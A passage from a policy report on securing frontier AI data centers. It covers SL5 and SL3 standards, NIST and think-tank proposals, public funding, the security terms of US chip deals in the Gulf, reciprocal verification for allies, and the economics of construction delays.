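How far a site is from SL5 also depends on whether it trains models or only runs them. RAND, which considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, said in August 2026 that developers could use proven technology to build an SL5 site for running finished models. The site would have fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted access, so RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim is an engineering judgment rather than a report on a working site, since RAND's suggested next steps are detailed design and prototypes. The claim doesn't cover training,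 which needs more chips and software that changes often.

### Which standards exist, and are any binding?

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains leading models. It concluded that the standards were not designed for such sites. They mostly depend on defenders being able to inspect traffic as it enters or leaves the building. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators, where the usual inspection points don't exist.

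The standards also give too little protection to checkpoints. Responding to an intrusion is harder in a training cluster because isolating suspicious machines can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

The foundation recommends adapting existing standards instead of writing new ones. The usual method is an overlay, which changes or adds to a general catalog of security measures to suit one kind of system. In the meantime, the foundation says operators should start from NIST's set of controls for high-impact systems, treat checkpoint storage and the management network as highly sensitive, and write plans for responding to sabotage of a training run.

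The SL5 standard is an overlay on the same NIST catalog. Its working copy, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families and keeps the target of 2028 or 2029. RAND also has a standard for SL3, which most companies could presumably reach sooner. NIST (2026) lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre on the agenda for a July 22 online workshop, but RAND doesn't seem to have published the standard.

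NIST organized the two-day workshop as part of its effort to develop standards for secure AI data centers. The agenda also includes talks on the SL5 standard, on protecting power and cooling, and on using a framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for an AI supercomputer. NIST doesn't seem to have published any conclusions from the workshop, but four days after it ended, NIST released the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, who were both on the program. The draft is meant to prepare for later guidelines, and its comment period closed on September 25.

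| Document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Draft of March 2026, updated in June | Nobody, unless a company adopts it |
| RAND's SL3 standard | On a workshop agenda in July 2026, text apparently unpublished | Nobody, as far as is known |
| NIST's security analysis | Draft of July 2026, comments closed in September | Nobody, though companies can use it voluntarily |
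| Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis | Published in February 2026 | Nobody, since it only offers recommendations |

A voluntary standard can become binding if a law, license or contract requires it. RAND has described several ways to apply such standards. A government could enforce them for high-risk developers, or authorize developers that want to work for federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves while the government supplies intelligence and technical help. The United States currently seems closest to self-regulation. Federal contracts are probably the easiest next step, because a government can set terms for its own suppliers without regulating the whole industry. But they would have no effect on a developer that doesn't want the government as a customer.

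### National policy and public money

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. A year later, that had led to the NIST workshop and a draft covering only the computing environment. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large US data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. A site approved when the Action Plan appeared could therefore open in mid-2027, perhaps before NIST has final guidelines. IAPS warns that some security features have to be built in from the start.

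Britain has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, so operators get more government help preparing for and handling serious incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies that provide data center services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. That doesn't include data centers a company runs only for itself, so a developer that trains models in its own data center could fall outside that part of the rules. Neither measure was designed specifically for the attackers that SL5 is meant to withstand.

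Several proposals would use public money. Nevo wants a national program to secure hardware, software, staff and facilities, so that the United States has the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important. IAPS suggests grants, challenge prizes and two new posts at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, to manage work on AI hardware and supply chains. Rosen and Covino propose a small secure site for running models, to test cost and feasibility. They also want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models and helps write the data center standards.

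These are small sums by the industry's standards. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The $84 million, which would have to pay for all of the center's work, would be about 0.013 percent of that.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue against spending public money on electricity subsidies or tax breaks for such a profitable industry. Their argument applies less to security research, because a company will usually build a profitable data center without a subsidy but has less reason to pay for research that also protects its competitors.

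### What the Gulf agreements require

The United States can set security terms for AI data centers abroad because it controls exports of the chips they use. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an October 2025 CSET brief by Chavez, compares four deals in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

The most detailed terms concern Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company aligned with the UAE government. In 2024, with input from the US and UAE governments, the two companies made a binding agreement to comply with US export law, raise security standards and prevent anyone from diverting the technology. G42 also has to check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and disputes can go to arbitration in London and lead to financial penalties.

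These commitments are serious, but the text of the agreement is secret, so outsiders can't tell what evidence the committee sees. The agreement also appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, so G42 could run other AI projects outside it.

Stargate UAE, the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi, had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote. Under a preliminary deal between the governments, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 400,000 would go to American companies operating there and 100,000 to G42. Chavez expected the licenses to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel, and to require logs, audits and a US right of inspection.

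Chavez expected similar terms for the first 18,000 chips that Nvidia planned to deliver to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Amazon's separate project with Humain had no published security agreement and relied on ordinary export controls, Saudi rules and the companies' internal checks. Many details of the Gulf deals were still under negotiation in October 2025, so the terms may have changed since then.

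### Do allies get evidence in return?

The American AI Exports Program could extend this approach to many more countries. President Trump launched it in July 2025 to help American companies sell packages of chips, models and applications abroad, with federal financing, faster export licenses and diplomatic support. The Commerce Department was months late in inviting proposals from industry, according to IFP, an American think tank that submitted advice on the program in December 2025.

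IFP wants baseline security rules for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of computing power. The seller would verify customers, document how they use the chips and report on compliance. Chips sent to countries with a high risk of smuggling might also need location checks. For countries that aren't close allies, IFP prefers data centers run by American companies, partly because the operator could revoke a customer's access.

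Partner governments may see that power as a threat. To reassure them, IFP suggests putting data centers in their countries and offering confidential computing, which runs a customer's work inside a trusted execution environment. IFP also proposes a toolkit that would let partners test American models themselves.

Other plans are mainly about supply chains and investment. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative aims to build a coalition that can secure key parts of the AI supply chain, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it is not yet clear how this will work. They propose a loose coalition of democracies that would approve one another's investments faster, do joint safety research and share rules for transparency, testing and incident reports. Members could also get easier access to chips if they maintain common standards, for example on data center security. Belfield's 2024 proposal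 would similarly make access to chips depend on certified regulation.

| Arrangement | Evidence for the American side | Evidence for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Quarterly review by a joint committee | The same review, for systems in the UAE |
| Planned chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Logs, audits and inspections | None published |
| Exports program, as IFP would design it | Customer checks, usage records and some location checks | Independent tests of American models |
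| Carnegie's proposed coalition | Shared incident and transparency reports | The same reports, but no specified check of chip use |

Nothing in the last column would show an ally what the chips in an American data center are doing. Confidential computing comes closest, because a foreign customer could receive a signed report from the American chips that run its own work, but the report wouldn't cover the other chips in the data center.

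In the NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification by design", in which an operator builds continuous monitoring and compliance checks into the data center from the start. They expect this to create trust among users, operators and exporters. It could also help an allied government if the operator agreed to share the results, though the draft doesn't discuss what allies would need.

The imbalance matters because most of the chips are in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the country hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, compared with less than 5 percent in the EU. An ally that fears a secret lead in AI therefore has more reason to ask about American sites than about sites in the Gulf.

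Washington has little commercial need to offer allies reciprocal checks. IFP estimates that American companies sold roughly 11 million AI data center chips in 2025, while China made between 200,000 and 805,000, so buyers have few alternatives. But some allies have bargaining power, because the Netherlands and Japan make advanced chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea make the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States couldn't quickly replace these capabilities, however much it invested at home. These countries could ask for reciprocal checks in exchange for cooperation, though there is no public sign that any has.

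### Who pays, and what does delay cost?

The operator pays for most security measures, but others share the benefits. If a rival state steals a model or sabotages a site that the military relies on, much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the operator's budget. IAPS therefore expects private companies to underinvest in security.

Operators may resist measures that delay a data center's opening more than measures that only add expense. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. A three-month delay costs about $178 million. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions about prices and demand.

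The same model gives a rough estimate of when a delay is worth accepting. A new site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a six-month outage would cost it around $1.2 billion in revenue. A measure that delays the opening by three months breaks even if it reduces the chance of such an outage by about 15 percentage points ($178 million divided by $1.2 billion). A measure that delays the opening by a year would have to reduce that chance by about 46 points.

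Few operators are likely to think the risk of sabotage is that high. The calculation leaves out stolen models and harm to other people, which are the main arguments for SL5. It also leaves out the price of the measures and the fall in revenue as the chips age. But it helps explain why a commercial operator might buy spare transformers and better fences yet refuse to wait a year for a hardened building.

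It also supports adding protection early. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a month's delay before they arrive costs about $60 million on average, based on the three-month figure. Closing a full site for a month to improve its security could cost more than three times as much.

Insurance can spread some of the risk, but many commercial policies exclude armed conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million after the fighting began. IAPS thinks a recognized standard would let companies show insurers and investors how secure they are. If insurers charged less to cover safer sites, operators would recover some of what they spent on security.

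Delay is even more worrying for a company that thinks it is in a race. Rosen and Covino estimate that China is seven to eight months behind the leading American developers. Switching to SL5 could take three to six months, even if it goes as quickly as the SL5 Task Force hopes. If a developer had to stop work during the switch, it could lose most of that lead. Preparing buildings and hardware in advance would shorten the interruption, but the company would have to pay for them without knowing whether it would ever need them.

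Another obstacle is that only a few companies make the specialized hardware, so the Foundation for American Innovation expects buyers to have limited power to demand better security. A developer that refused to buy chips without stronger protection might wait longer than its competitors to get any.

Governments face a similar problem, because a country that makes its data centers slower to build may lose them to another. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth place among ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Governments therefore have a reason to avoid strict rules even if they agree that the sites are too vulnerable. Foreign buyers could see security conditions as another form of American control. IFP notes that many countries want American technology without depending on it.

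Faster permits might overcome some of this resistance at little public cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend quicker approval for data centers that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. A government could add security to those conditions. Approval three months earlier would be worth roughly $178 million to a 100-megawatt site, which could pay for a lot of protection. If several allies adopted the same condition, none would lose projects to the others over it.
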